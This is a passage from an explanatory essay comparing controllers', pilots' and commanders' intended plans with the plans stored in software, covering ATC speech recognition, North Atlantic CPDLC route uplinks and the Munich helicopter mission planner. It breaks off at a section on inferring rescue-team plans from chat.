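The later projects counted units, conditions, corrections and commands to several aircraft in one transmission, which the early ones left out, so the lower rate in the last row doesn't mean that the technology got worse. The MALORCA row is the most relevant to daily use because it includes speech from controllers on duty. But many of the earlier rates come from processing finished recordings, and Ohneiser says the rates controllers experience live are usually a few percentage points lower.

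PROSA also measured the effect on the controllers, who had to keep the label beside each aircraft on the radar screen up to date with the speeds, heights and headings they had assigned. When they typed everything, 11% of the entries were missing or wrong, compared with 4% when they used speech recognition. ATC Network's *SESAR Interview Airspace World* reports that the time the 12 controllers spent clicking fell from 12,800 seconds to 405. That exaggerates the saving, because they now had to check what the software had entered. Ohneiser estimates that, after allowing for checking, they saved a little over a third of the time spent on labels. The controllers also did better on a second task they were to attempt only when traffic allowed, which suggests that they had attention to spare.

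In a follow-up to AcListant, flights through the Düsseldorf approach area were 77 seconds shorter with speech recognition than when controllers had to type in every instruction, the same comparison as at Vienna. Ohneiser says that no rule today requires so much typing, and in current practice controllers leave many instructions out of the system. The trials are good evidence that speech recognition is a better way to inform the software than typing, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve on current practice.

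### What one wrong command does

A command that the recogniser gets wrong is more harmful than one it misses, because it puts a false instruction into the plan. When the recogniser misses a command, the planner relies on radar alone, as it did before.

Suppose BMA419 has 30 nautical miles to fly to the runway and DLH123 has 31, both at 220 knots. They would land 16 seconds apart, which is far too close. The controller slows BMA419 to 180 knots so that DLH123 can go first. The software recognises the speed command correctly but gets the call sign wrong and assigns the command to DLH123. If the aircraft hold their speeds, the landing times are as follows.

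| | BMA419 lands after | DLH123 lands after | First to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 8 min 11 s | 8 min 27 s | BMA419 |
| Controller's instruction: BMA419 slows | 10 min 0 s | 8 min 27 s | DLH123 |
| Software's record: DLH123 slows | 8 min 11 s | 10 min 20 s | BMA419 |

Because of the error, the system plan has BMA419 landing nearly two minutes too early and DLH123 nearly two minutes too late. The false command also fits the software's original order, so nothing prompts the software to revise it. If the controller followed the software's next suggestion, she might undo her own arrangement.

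An automatic plausibility check would probably miss this error, since both aircraft are on the frequency and either could reasonably slow to 180 knots. Radar would eventually reveal it. DLH123, still flying at 220 knots, would be 10 seconds ahead of the false plan after 45 seconds, though at first the pilot would seem to be slow to obey. Smaller errors take longer to show up. If an aircraft flies at 240 knots and the plan assumes 250, it takes more than four minutes to fall 10 seconds behind.

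As at Cali, a correct readback doesn't show what the software has stored. Someone has to check the stored command, and the trials handled this differently. In the 2012 simulation, the only safeguard was the automatic consistency check. At Vienna, the recognised value appeared in purple in the aircraft's label, and the controller clicked a tick to accept it or a cross to reject it. In trials with ten controllers who each ran several small airports remotely, the software recognised only 82.9% of commands, and it entered a command automatically after ten seconds unless the controller corrected it.

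In *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues describe another arrangement, for the controllers who direct taxiing aircraft at Frankfurt. In their simulator, the software discarded commands for flights that another controller was handling and implausible commands, such as one sending a newly landed aircraft to a runway for take-off. It held back a new destination until the rest of the transmission had arrived, because the next words might specify the route. It then displayed the result, with an undo button for some commands, and the controller corrected any errors. The software recognised 91.8% of the commands.

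The ten-second rule saves clicks, and earlier approach controllers had asked for automatic acceptance. But it treats silence as agreement, when the controller may have been too busy with another aircraft to check the entry, especially in heavy traffic. A tick is better evidence, though it takes a click for each command, and some controllers will presumably tick without looking. Even with ticks and crosses, 4% of the label entries at Vienna were missing or wrong. It would make sense for a planner to require a tick only when a command changes the landing order, and to accept the rest automatically. A controller could then check the new order directly, instead of working out how a wrong speed would affect it.

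Even a correctly recognised command contains only part of the controller's plan. She tells BMA419 to slow down, and the software infers that DLH123 now goes first. This is feasible here because there are few kinds of command and the software already has every aircraft's position, but inferring a whole plan from open conversation is much harder.

### Checking readbacks, and the step into service

Software that can recognise pilots' speech as well as controllers' could compare each instruction with its readback and warn the controller if they differ. In June 2022, a DLR-led project called HAAWAII tried this in the operations room of Isavia, Iceland's air traffic service, with six controllers who staged readback errors. According to Ohneiser, the software detected 80% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 11%. It misrecognised 5% of the controllers' words and 10% of the pilots'.

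Staged errors make the task look easier than it is, because real ones are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 readbacks are wrong and the software catches 16. If it also misrecognises 2.4% of commands, as at Vienna, and each mistake looks like a discrepancy, it will produce 24 false alarms along with the 16 real ones, and controllers would soon stop paying attention. With an error rate of 0.2%, a twelfth of Vienna's, there would be two false alarms. Ohneiser gives the same 0.2% as the highest error rate that would keep false alarms below 10%. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing such warnings, adds that word error rate doesn't measure how recognition errors affect pilots and controllers in a critical event, and that the events in which speech recognition would help most are rare.

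The main trials with controllers had all finished by the end of 2022, so they don't show what the newest speech models could do. Since then, progress has been more visible in product development than in published results from control rooms. DLR and European partners assessed eight hazardous situations at an approach controller's desk and, according to DLR (2023), expect no additional risk. In May 2026 the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz (2026) announced a product developed with DLR that passes information from radio conversations to radar displays and flight data systems. The company says it will demonstrate the product at a trade fair, but names no control centre that uses it. Ohneiser considers the technology ready for operational use, but writes that speech recognition is still hard to find at controllers' desks.

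One obstacle is getting training data. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026), in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, explain that access to operational recordings is restricted and that experts who can transcribe them are expensive, so they collected speech from hobbyists who play at air traffic control online. Another obstacle is keeping the recogniser up to date. Recognisers have particular trouble with words that are rare in their training data, such as the invented names of route points, and the airspace can change every month. DLR says that adapting and maintaining a recogniser by hand can cost three to seven times as much as the licence. Its *SELF-MADE-ATC* project, which runs until 2027, aims to automate the updates.

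## North Atlantic routes: sending the plan as data instead of speech

When a controller sends a route change as text, no software has to understand speech. Controller-pilot data link displays the change in the cockpit, and the crew can load it into the flight management computer without typing it. This helps a lot over the Atlantic, where a route is a string of positions such as 46N050W (46 degrees north, 50 degrees west). By voice, the controller reads out every digit, a pilot writes them down and reads them back, and then someone types them in. With data link, nobody can mishear the message, the crew can reread it, and the computer receives the characters the controller sent.

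Data link therefore narrows the gap that readback left on flight 965, but the crew still have to load the message. In early 2025, crews made so many mistakes with these messages that Gander, the Canadian centre controlling much of the western North Atlantic, went back to giving some route changes by voice for 14 months.

### How a route change reaches the aircraft

Gander used to issue each flight a clearance for the crossing. Since December 2024, crews have followed the flight plan they filed unless a controller changes it. IATA's *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, gives an example. The filed route runs through PORTI, 47N050W, 49N040W, 51N030W, 52N020W, LIMRI and XETBO to EVRIN. The controller wants the flight further south and sends this message:

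```
CLEARED TO EVRIN VIA SUPRY 46N050W 48N040W 50N030W 51N020W DINIM ELSOX EVRIN
```

The whole exchange has eight steps:

1. The crew send a request 60 to 90 minutes before they reach the ocean, which the controller uses for planning.
2. If the filed route conflicts with other traffic, the controller sends a new one, and the ground system stores it as the route the aircraft should fly.
3. The crew read the message. On some aircraft, the route after "VIA" may stay hidden until they press LOAD.
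4. They press LOAD, which copies the new route into the flight management computer but doesn't activate it.
5. They compare the loaded route with the clearance. They may also have to re-enter winds, temperatures and limits on height and speed.
6. They press EXECUTE on a Boeing or ACTIVATE on an Airbus, and the new route replaces the old one.
7. They answer WILCO, short for "will comply".
8. About five minutes later, the controller sends CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE, and the crew reply with the route in their computer.

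Loading removes the typing, but the crew still have to read carefully at steps 3 and 5, and the differences can be small. Changing 49N040W to 4930N040W moves that point by half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025), from the United Nations aviation agency, identifies half-degree points as a common feature of changes that crews failed to act on. Such differences are easy to miss, and IATA's briefing contains one that is evidently a typing error. In one of its examples, the message has 4939N040W and the loaded route has 4930N040W, which is nine nautical miles away.

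### Accepted but not loaded

The *North Atlantic (NAT)* notice, issued by the US regulator, the FAA, in January 2026, described the main problem. Crews answered WILCO to a new route, then replied to CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE before they had loaded it. Richard Boll of the US business aviation association explains in NBAA (2026) that in that case the computer sends the route it is currently using. A crew could thus agree to the new route, intend to fly it, and report the old one to the controller.

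Crews also misread two standard messages. Some took "cleared to EVRIN via", which is followed by a new route, as permission to fly straight to EVRIN, an understandable mistake if the display hides the rest of the message. Others took "cleared route clearance" to mean they should keep the route they had filed, when it introduces a new one.

The earlier message format also had a fault, because the new route could end at a point that wasn't on the filed plan. If the controller cleared the flight only as far as ELSOX, for example, the computer had no link from there to the rest of the route, and the crew had to make one by hand before they reached the ocean.

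*Back to the Radio* (Mumford, 2025) reports that the confusion created extra radio work for controllers. From 5 May 2025, controllers gave eastbound crews any change to their oceanic route by voice until the crews reached the ocean. Gander had planned to do this until the end of the year. In December, NAV CANADA, the company that runs Canada's air traffic control, extended the arrangement in *AIP Canada Supplement 130/2025* (2025), citing controllers' workload and pilots' confusion. Shieff (2026), in *Gander's Bringing Back CPDLC Oceanic Reroutes*, puts more weight on the gaps in the loaded routes.

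Data link resumed on 3 July 2026, according to NAV CANADA's *AIP Canada Supplement 065/2026* (2026). The new route now ends at a point on the filed plan, so the two join automatically, and controllers use voice only when that isn't possible. NAV CANADA also tells crews to send WILCO only after they have loaded, reviewed and activated the route. If they follow this order, WILCO shows that the change is in the computer and that the pilots know about it.

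The new format closes the gaps, but a pilot can still read "cleared to EVRIN" as "fly straight to EVRIN" or press WILCO too early. Shieff considers crew error a persistent problem across the region. Procedures differ between the two sides of the ocean, which may make errors more likely. ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Sixty Second Meeting* (2026) records that Shanwick, the centre on the British side, will keep issuing oceanic clearances until further notice.

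### Did errors really rise by 71%?

*NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks* (NBAA and Shieff, February 2026) reports that the agency monitoring North Atlantic safety counted 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. These are errors in which an aircraft left, or would have left, its cleared route to one side. Errors of all kinds rose 29% to 600. ICAO's annual report, published later, puts the total at 661, up 38% from 478.

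Traffic also grew, but much less. Flight hours in the region rose by about 6%, from the 2.25 million in ICAO's *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* (2024) to 2.39 million. Flight hours are a more reliable basis for rates than ICAO's count of 1.6 million flights in 2025, which probably counts a flight again each time it enters another control area. The 2019 figure in ICAO's planning documents was just over 600,000 flights, and flight hours have grown by only 16% since then.

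| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Change per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral errors, February count | about 278 | 475 | +71% | +61% |
| All errors, February count | about 465 | 600 | +29% | +22% |
| All events, annual report | 478 | 661 | +38% | +30% |
| Lateral deviations per 100,000 flight hours, annual report | 8.26 | 8.77 | | +6% |

Growth in traffic therefore explains only a small part of the rise. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the top one, because a rate of 8.77 per 100,000 flight hours implies about 210 lateral deviations in 2025, fewer than half of the 475 in the February count. The larger number probably includes errors that controllers caught before the aircraft left its route. NBAA also attributes the 475 to Gander alone, while Shieff treats it as a figure for the whole region. ICAO's planning group has complained that North Atlantic bodies define their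 data differently.

The rest of ICAO's report supports this explanation. The crew's flight plan differed from their clearance in 39% of events, or about 258, and controllers prevented the deviation in 90% of those. The estimated risk of collision when aircraft stray sideways fell from 8.1 to 4.9 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, meeting the target of 5 for the first time since 2021. So crews' plans differed from their clearances much more often in 2025, but the number of aircraft that flew the wrong route seems to have risen only slightly.

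ICAO attributes the increase in reports mainly to the end of oceanic clearances. Gander accounted for most of the increase in the first months of 2025, and its numbers returned to normal in the second half of the year. The drop fits the switch to voice in May, though crews were also getting used to the new procedure. Differences between flight plan and clearance were already the largest category of lateral deviations in 2019, at 30%, according to OPSGROUP's summary of that year's figures.

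### Comparing two stored routes

Controllers prevented so many deviations partly because Gander's system compares the two stored plans directly. When a controller issues a new route, the system stores it. The aircraft automatically reports its position and intended route, and the system compares these reports with the stored route. If they differ, the controller gets what Gander calls an out-of-conformance alert.

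This alert, unlike one based on radar alone, can come while the aircraft is still on the stretch that the old and new routes share. In an example from OPSGROUP, a controller cleared a flight from Lisbon to Newark through 45N050W, but the crew reported 44N050W, as in their original flight plan. The two points differ by one digit and are 60 nautical miles apart. The controller corrected the crew before the aircraft went off course.

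Alerts take up controllers' time because they have to find out whether the crew loaded the wrong route, haven't loaded the new one yet or answered the question too early. The FAA warns that this can distract controllers from more important work. The comparison also isn't standard everywhere. SESAR JU's *A Fundamental Shift Away from Tactical Voice Clearances*, an undated page from the European research programme, describes current operations as having no automated check that air and ground trajectories agree.

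The comparison also can't show what the crew believe. In the following cases, the controller wants the aircraft to fly the southern route to EVRIN.

| What happened | Crew expect to fly | Aircraft's computer | Ground system | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew accept the change but don't load it | Southern route | Filed route | Southern route | Yes |
| Crew misread the message and enter "direct EVRIN" | Straight to EVRIN | Straight to EVRIN | Southern route | Yes |
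| Crew load and activate the change without reading it | Filed route | Southern route | Southern route | No |
| Controller sends a wrong route and the crew load it | Wrong route | Wrong route | Wrong route | No |

In the third case the aircraft will fly correctly, but the pilots will expect it to pass through points that are no longer on its route. When it turns at SUPRY, they may think the computer has made a mistake and override it. To prevent such mistaken expectations, OPSGROUP recommends that pilots keep only one master flight plan in the cockpit, showing the route as currently cleared, and that they independently copy and cross-check every clearance.

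Even when sent as data, a name can refer to more than one place. ICAO (2026) describes data-link route changes in which two points shared a five-letter name and the aircraft's database selected the wrong one. This resembles the mix-up over the letter R on flight 965, except that here software selected the point. Comparing coordinates rather than names would expose the error.

### Can pilots spot a bad clearance?

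In the last row of the table, only a person can catch the mistake. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested how well pilots catch such mistakes and whether automatic loading makes them worse at it. Nine airline pilots each flew ten approaches in a simulator based on the Boeing 757 and 767. On each approach they received five changes to their clearance, two of them bad. One led into thunderstorms, and the other contained a routing error, such as a runway number that didn't exist at their destination. The changes arrived by voice, as text or as a line on the map, and the pilots either typed them in or loaded them with two keystrokes.

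The pilots received 163 bad clearances and caught 96% of those that led into storms. They caught only 55% of the routing errors, even after Hahn and Hansman left out 28 that were ambiguous. The map showed storms alongside the route, and pilots expect to avoid them. An odd route can have a good reason the crew don't know about, and one pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

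The pilots caught 64% of the routing errors when they loaded the change automatically and 42% when they typed it in. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took attention away from judging the route. The result is suggestive at best, because it rests on 52 clearances and about five more catches among the typed ones would have closed the gap. The simulator's keyboard also had an unfamiliar layout, which probably made typing harder than in a real aircraft. A 1996 master's thesis found instead that crews may be less likely to notice errors in messages they load automatically. It is unclear from these two studies whether automatic loading makes pilots more or less alert.

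There is better evidence for showing the change on a map. Pilots rejected every route into a storm as soon as it appeared on the graphical display, compared with 52% of them with text and 56% with voice, although they caught nearly all the rest later. They also caught routing errors sooner on the map. Showing a new oceanic route next to the old one might help crews notice that "cleared to EVRIN" doesn't mean a straight line. But a wrong oceanic route could still look sensible, and the experiment didn't test errors of that kind.

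### Voice and data link compared

In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area* (Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues, 2013), ten airline crews flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. Each crew made six approaches to San Francisco and received about 16 instructions per approach, some by voice and some by data link. Half the instructions included something to do later, such as turning at a named point.

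On average, the crews took 4.0 seconds to acknowledge an instruction by voice and 34.2 seconds by data link. A thirty-second delay can matter close to an airport, but it matters much less to a crew still an hour from the ocean. The crews took longer to acknowledge messages they could load automatically than other data-link messages. Martin and colleagues suggest that the crews may have checked these messages more carefully, or needed time to work out which parts would load.

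Of the 920 messages, 57 led to at least one communication error, such as a pilot stating the wrong speed. Voice produced significantly more of these errors than data link. Nearly all of the difference came from exchanges between pilots and the controller; errors between the two pilots were about equally common with either method. Part of the difference arises because voice requires a spoken readback and data link doesn't, so pilots using data link had fewer chances to say something wrong to the controller. The researchers counted errors in what people said, not in what they entered or flew, so the result doesn't show that data link puts the right route in the computer more often.

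Another 290 messages led somebody to ask for clarification, and the two methods didn't differ significantly in how often this happened. Crews asked more questions and made more errors when a message was long or included an instruction to carry out later. Martin and colleagues point out that keeping the text on the screen helps with memory but doesn't resolve doubt about when an instruction applies. An oceanic route change is long and takes effect over several hours, so a crew can misunderstand it even with the complete message in front of them.

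## A helicopter commander and a mission planner that guesses his plan

Gander's software can compare two routes because computers hold both, but part of a plan may exist only in somebody's head. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, tried to work around this by having software estimate the rest of a plan from the part already entered. *The MMP* (Strenzke and Schulte, 2011) describes the result, the Mixed-Initiative Mission Planner, so called because either the person or the software can start a change to the plan. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) gives a fuller account and reports trials with army pilots.

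The missions took place in a simulator. A transport helicopter carries troops across the front line to a drop zone, and three reconnaissance drones fly about five minutes ahead of it to look for threats. The aircraft may cross the front line only through certain corridors, each open for a limited time. One pilot flies the helicopter. The other, the commander, plans the mission, directs the drones and identifies the vehicles they photograph. He must enter about 12 tasks for each drone, such as "cross the front line" or "scan this route", one at a time on a map. He also has to replan in flight, because in every mission a threat turns up at a landing site and a second order arrives once the troops are on the ground.

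### Four plans and two planners

Strenzke distinguishes four plans:

- The human plan is the one the commander has in mind. If he has agreed it with the other pilot, it is also the team's plan.
- The system plan is the stored one, as in the earlier cases. Here it consists of the drones' tasks.
- The assumed human plan is the software's estimate of the complete plan the commander has in mind.
- The reference plan is the one the software would make if it ignored everything he has entered.

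Two copies of the same planning program produce the last two. Both receive the current situation and the mission order, written in PDDL. One copy, which Strenzke calls the Slave instance, must keep every task the commander has entered and add whatever is missing until all the aircraft are back at base. The other, the Free instance, plans without the commander's tasks. "Bound planner" and "free planner" are clearer names for them.

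Both planners try to make the total cost of the plan as low as possible. Most of the cost comes from flying the helicopter over hostile ground, which is cheaper if more drones have scanned the route first:

cost of a stretch = (k − number of drones that scanned it) × length × price per kilometre

Here k is a constant. The planner adds penalties for departing from the mission order and for landing at a threatened or unscanned site, plus a small penalty for every flight.

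The assistant, the part of the software that communicates with the commander, uses these plans to give warnings and proposals. The assumed human plan shows when each task has to start. The assistant warns the commander only if a task is nearly due and he hasn't entered it, with a message such as "UAV1 needs follow-up task". He can then ask for a proposal and accept or reject it.

The second use is to compare the costs of the two complete plans. If the assumed human plan costs much more than the reference plan, the commander may have made a mistake, and the assistant can offer him the reference plan. As an example, Strenzke and Schulte suggest that the assistant compare the costs 20 seconds after both planners start and step in if the gap exceeds 10,000 cost units.

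This second use mostly stayed at the design stage. In the trials, the assistant proposed a whole new plan only in special cases, such as when the current plan no longer met the mission's goals or a threat blocked a landing site. The researchers never finished the analysis they needed to set the thresholds.

### The same gap for two different reasons

The costs in this example are invented. The helicopter must fly 60 kilometres over hostile ground each way, k is 4 and the price is 200 per kilometre. The commander told drones 1 and 2 to scan the main route and drone 3 to scan an alternate route, but entered nothing for the way back. The bound planner keeps his three tasks and adds a return flight on which all three drones scan the helicopter's route. The free planner puts all three drones on the main route in both directions.

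| Invented cost | Assumed human plan | Reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter's way in | (4 − 2) × 60 × 200 = 24,000 | (4 − 3) × 60 × 200 = 12,000 |
| Helicopter's way back | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Drone flights | 700 | 500 |
| Total | 36,700 | 24,500 |

The gap is 12,200, which is above the threshold, so the assistant offers the reference plan. If the commander wanted all three drones on the main route but selected the wrong route for drone 3, the offer shows him his mistake, and he accepts the reference plan.

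Now suppose he sent drone 3 to the alternate route deliberately, because the main route might be blocked and he wants another one ready. His entries are the same, so the costs and the offer are the same too, but this time the offer is a false alarm. If he accepts it in a hurry, he loses his fallback.

In a third version, he enters all three drones on the main route and then tells the other pilot they should keep one on the alternate. A radio call interrupts him before he changes the entry. The two planners now produce the same plan, so there is no gap.

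| Commander wants drone 3 on | He has entered | Plan mismatch? | Cost gap | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | Alternate route | Yes | 12,200 | Offers the reference plan |
| Alternate route | Alternate route | No | 12,200 | Offers the reference plan |
| Alternate route | Main route | Yes | 0 | Stays silent |

The cost gap shows how much the commander's entries raise the plan's cost as the planner calculates it, so it reveals a plan mismatch only if the mismatch happens to raise that cost. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the first two cases have the same gap and any threshold would treat them alike. The result also depends on factors unrelated to the commander's intention. If the hostile stretch were 40 kilometres long, the gap would be 8,200, and the assistant would not flag the wrong entry.

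The trials resembled the second case. The pilots usually sent two drones along the main route and one along an alternate. The planner didn't account for threats that nobody had found yet, so it treated the third drone's flight as wasted. Two of the eight pilots added "keep one drone as reserve" to a questionnaire that hadn't mentioned it, and gave it an average importance of 97.5 out of 100. Scanning the main landing zone, the highest-rated goal on the printed list, averaged 82.4.

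The assistant raised few false alarms of this kind because it warned only about missing tasks, not about the pilots' existing ones. Strenzke concludes that planning for uncertainty can be left to the human. That worked in the trials, but because the assistant did not check existing tasks, it could not catch a wrong entry.

A better repair would be to let the commander tell the software his reason, by entering "keep one drone on the alternate route" as a requirement of the mission. The free planner would then have to meet it too, so both plans would cost 36,700 and the false alarm would disappear. The planner's input format allowed both fixed requirements and preferences with a penalty for breaking them, but the cockpit offered only a few such choices, all for the helicopter, such as which corridor or drop zone to use. Strenzke thinks a commander has too little time in flight to adjust the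 cost formula itself.

### What the commander hasn't entered

Strenzke and Schulte acknowledge that the assistant can evaluate only the system plan, because the human plan is hard to obtain. They expect the assumed human plan to get closer to the real one with each task the commander enters. This is reasonable while he is filling in the details of a plan he has already settled on. But if he changes his mind, the bound planner must still include his old entry, so it completes a plan he has abandoned. The estimate stays wrong until he deletes that entry, no matter how many correct tasks he adds.

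The commander may also not have a complete plan to estimate. On a scale from −3 to +3, the pilots gave an average of +1.0 to the statement that it is best to enter incomplete drone plans, though their answers varied widely. They agreed more strongly (+1.8) that they plan around critical decisions, such as which corridor to use. If a commander hasn't yet decided how to get home, he has no return route for the software to guess. The bound planner produces one anyway, and the comparison includes it as though he had chosen it.

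The trials don't show how often crews agreed aloud on a change but didn't enter it. The researchers recorded sound and video in the cockpit and logged the pilots' entries, so they could have looked for such cases. But they measured workload, situation awareness, reconnaissance results and the pilots' opinions, and Strenzke doesn't report a count of such cases. The silence in the third case is therefore inferred from the design.

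The cockpit did provide opportunities for this. The crew planned the helicopter's route on one panel, and the commander entered the drones' tasks on another screen. Replanning the helicopter's route left the drones' tasks unchanged, to avoid confusing the commander with four new routes at once. Two pilots who agreed on a new drop zone might therefore have to enter it in both places. If they entered only the helicopter's part, its route would cross unscanned ground and the cost should rise, which the software could detect. If they entered neither part, both planners would keep planning for the old drop zone.

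### Eight pilots and 74 pieces of advice

In May 2011, eight German Army helicopter pilots tried the system. They had between 830 and 5,100 flying hours and worked in fixed pairs. Each pilot commanded two missions of 30 to 45 minutes, one with the assistant and one without.

The pilots followed 55 of the assistant's 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of its 17 proposals. Acceptance is weak evidence that the software had guessed the commander's plan, though Strenzke takes these figures as a sign of high quality. He also observed that some pilots rejected most proposals, even helpful ones, while others accepted poor ones, such as a plain transit flight when the drone should have scanned the route. The figures also don't show how many of the 19 ignored pieces of advice were false alarms.

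With the assistant, the commanders felt less time pressure (8.3% on the rating scale, against 13.7% without it) and knew more about the drones' tasks, which they already knew very well without it. Overall workload didn't differ significantly, and neither did reconnaissance results such as how long the helicopter flew over ground that no drone had photographed. The two improvements are uncertain because all the assisted missions were set in southern Germany and all the unassisted ones in northern Germany. Strenzke and Schulte also report, in their first results from four pilots, that the assisted missions came last, so practice may explain part of the difference.

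Pilots preferred advice about single tasks to complete new plans. Seven pilots rated the statement that single-task advice made sense at +1.7 on average. Only four rated the complete plans, and their ratings averaged +0.3 with a very wide spread.

Some of the complete plans were clearly bad. In one case, the planner had the troops walk to their target, so the crew saw a helicopter plan with no pick-up and no drop. The planner's rules allowed this, and although walking had a high cost, the program hadn't found a lower-cost plan in time. A reference plan like that would also spoil the cost comparison, because its cost would be so high that the commander's plan would look good beside it. The assistant would then stay silent even if he had made a serious mistake. The researchers later limited how far the troops could walk.

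The planners' speed was also a problem. They found a first plan and then kept improving it, so the result of a comparison depended on when the software made it. In one example, the plan built on the commander's entries became better than the reference plan only after 16 seconds. The planners took about 13 or 14 seconds on average to find a first plan but 75 to 93 seconds to find their best one, so a check at 20 seconds would often compare two plans that the planners were still improving.

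The software didn't always have two plans to compare. Strenzke counted 395 planning requests for which at least one planner found a plan. In 160 of them, about 40%, only one planner did so before the next request arrived. When the bound planner found no plan, the software couldn't distinguish an impossible entry by the commander from a search that needed more time.

Strenzke notes that pilots won't accept an assistant that warns early but is often wrong, or one that is usually right but warns too late. Changing the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. A rule that weighed each interruption by its expected effect on the team would be more useful than a fixed gap in cost. He also regards it as a weakness that the assistant didn't explain its proposals, because explanations would help the commander decide faster.

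### More help, quicker answers, less awareness

A later version of the Munich planner adjusted how much it helped to suit the situation. During planning on the ground, it normally corrected only errors. In flight, it proposed one change at a time, for example when a threat appeared on the route. If the mission's objective changed, it proposed a new helicopter route and drone tasks together. It also helped more when it estimated that the commander was overloaded. Before offering help, it checked whether he was already working on the problem.

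Four crews of current and former military pilots flew five missions each with this version. On the ground, the planner made proposals in only six of the 20 missions, and the pilots ignored or rejected them all. They accepted 13 of the 18 proposals made after a threat appeared, and about 90% of the larger ones made after a change of objective. These figures show when pilots want help, but not whether the planner improved the missions, because no crew flew without it. In three of the five cases where pilots rejected a new route after a threat, they switched to an alternative they already had ready in the software. The 2011 system couldn't store such alternatives.

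*Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (Schmitt, Roth and colleagues, 2018) tested a display that helped pilots understand what the planner was proposing, why, and what would follow. Pilots were more aware of the situation and performed better. The researchers could not show any change in trust, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because a good explanation should make pilots trust sound proposals more and bad ones less, and these effects could cancel out in an average rating.

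Help with planning can also create a new mismatch. If a pilot accepts a proposal without thinking it through, the system's plan changes but the plan in his head may not. An experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) suggests that this can happen. Ten military helicopter pilots each flew six short missions with three drones, while ground units asked to borrow the drones for their own tasks. The pilot had to fit each request into his plan by hand, by choosing from a set of workable solutions, or by accepting or changing the solution the software rated best. Partway through each mission, the researchers froze the simulation and asked him to mark the drones' positions on an empty map.

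| Average result | By hand | Choice of solutions | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (seconds) | 25.15 | 17.93 | 16.67 |
| Error in drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Area of uncertainty drawn around drones | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |
| Workload, from 0 (low) to 6 (high) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |

With a single proposal, pilots answered about a third faster than by hand but had a poorer idea of where the drones were. They seemed aware of this, because they drew larger areas around their guesses. Roth and Schulte suggest that a pilot who works out a solution remembers it and the reasons for it, while one who confirms a finished proposal remembers less.

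Choosing from several solutions gave 85% of the gain in speed without the loss of awareness, though pilots found it slightly more work. This looks like a good compromise, but the evidence is weak. Roth and Schulte first say that their results are not significant, then call some of the individual differences significant. Part of the gain in speed may also come from the controls, since the buttons for planning by hand were further apart.

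In the 2011 trials, by contrast, commanders knew more about the drones' tasks when they had the assistant. One explanation is that the earlier assistant mostly suggested one missing task at a time, so the commander still built the plan himself. But the two experiments also measured different things, since pilots can know what a drone is doing without knowing exactly where it is.

### Several planners in one mission

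Later work gives more people access to the plan. *Experimental Evaluation of Cloud-Based Synchronous Mult-Pilot Multiuav Mission Plan Generation* (Maier and Schulte, 2023) compares two ways of planning, using ten teams of two. In one, every pilot had equal and simultaneous access to all the drones through a shared online plan. Maier and Schulte think this could work with modifications. Each pilot could enter his own changes, but a change in the shared plan would no longer show that the others had agreed to it.

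*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a DLR design for manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which crewed aircraft and drones carry out missions together. Its example has two fighters with four drones each, a helicopter, a drone swarm and a mission commander. Each has a local AI planner, and the planners send one another tasks, limits and requests for changes. Such a mission has several system plans, so a change that two pilots agree on by radio may have to reach several planners.

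The software monitors indicators such as risk and available resources. If one leaves its preset limits, the software offers several new plans, and the pilot chooses one or edits it. The researchers take this trigger from 2025 work by Özcan and colleagues on planning for drone swarms. It should avoid the false alarm over the reserve drone, because a better-scoring plan alone doesn't set it off. But like the 2011 design, it can't detect when a pilot changes his mind without entering anything, because that doesn't change any indicator.

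The researchers have shown a mock-up of the display to German Air Force pilots in a workshop, and a simulator test is still to come. The researchers name awareness of the situation as a main concern. The pilots said it was especially important to give the system new limits and instructions efficiently, such as a no-fly zone or an order to keep half the drones within a certain distance of their own aircraft. Such a standing instruction would have let the 2011 commander protect his reserve drone with a single entry. Without it, he would have had to reject the plan that used the drone each time the software offered it.

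## Rescue planners: inferring the agreed plan from their conversation

The Munich software estimated the commander's plan from the tasks he had entered, so it missed any change he had only talked about. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) describes a program that instead takes the messages two people exchange while planning a rescue and infers the plan they agreed on. If it worked well enough, nobody would have to retype the plan for the robots. *Inferring Team Task Plans from Human Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2015) reports tests of an improved version on harder tasks.

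In the 2013 scenario, radioactive material has leaked in a building with eight rooms, A to H. Some rooms contain a patient whom a medical crew must examine, and others contain a broken valve that a mechanic must fix. A robot has to inspect each room before people enter it. The team has two robots, two medical crews and one mechanic, and every task takes one unit of time. Even this small problem allows more than a trillion plans.

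The participants planned in pairs by text chat, in a web tool modelled on one that emergency services use. Afterwards each person wrote down the final plan, and an analyst settled any differences between the two versions. The researchers compared the program's answer with the resulting plan. They assumed that every pair had reached an agreement, so the study doesn't cover meetings whose members leave with different plans.

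### Why the messages are poor evidence

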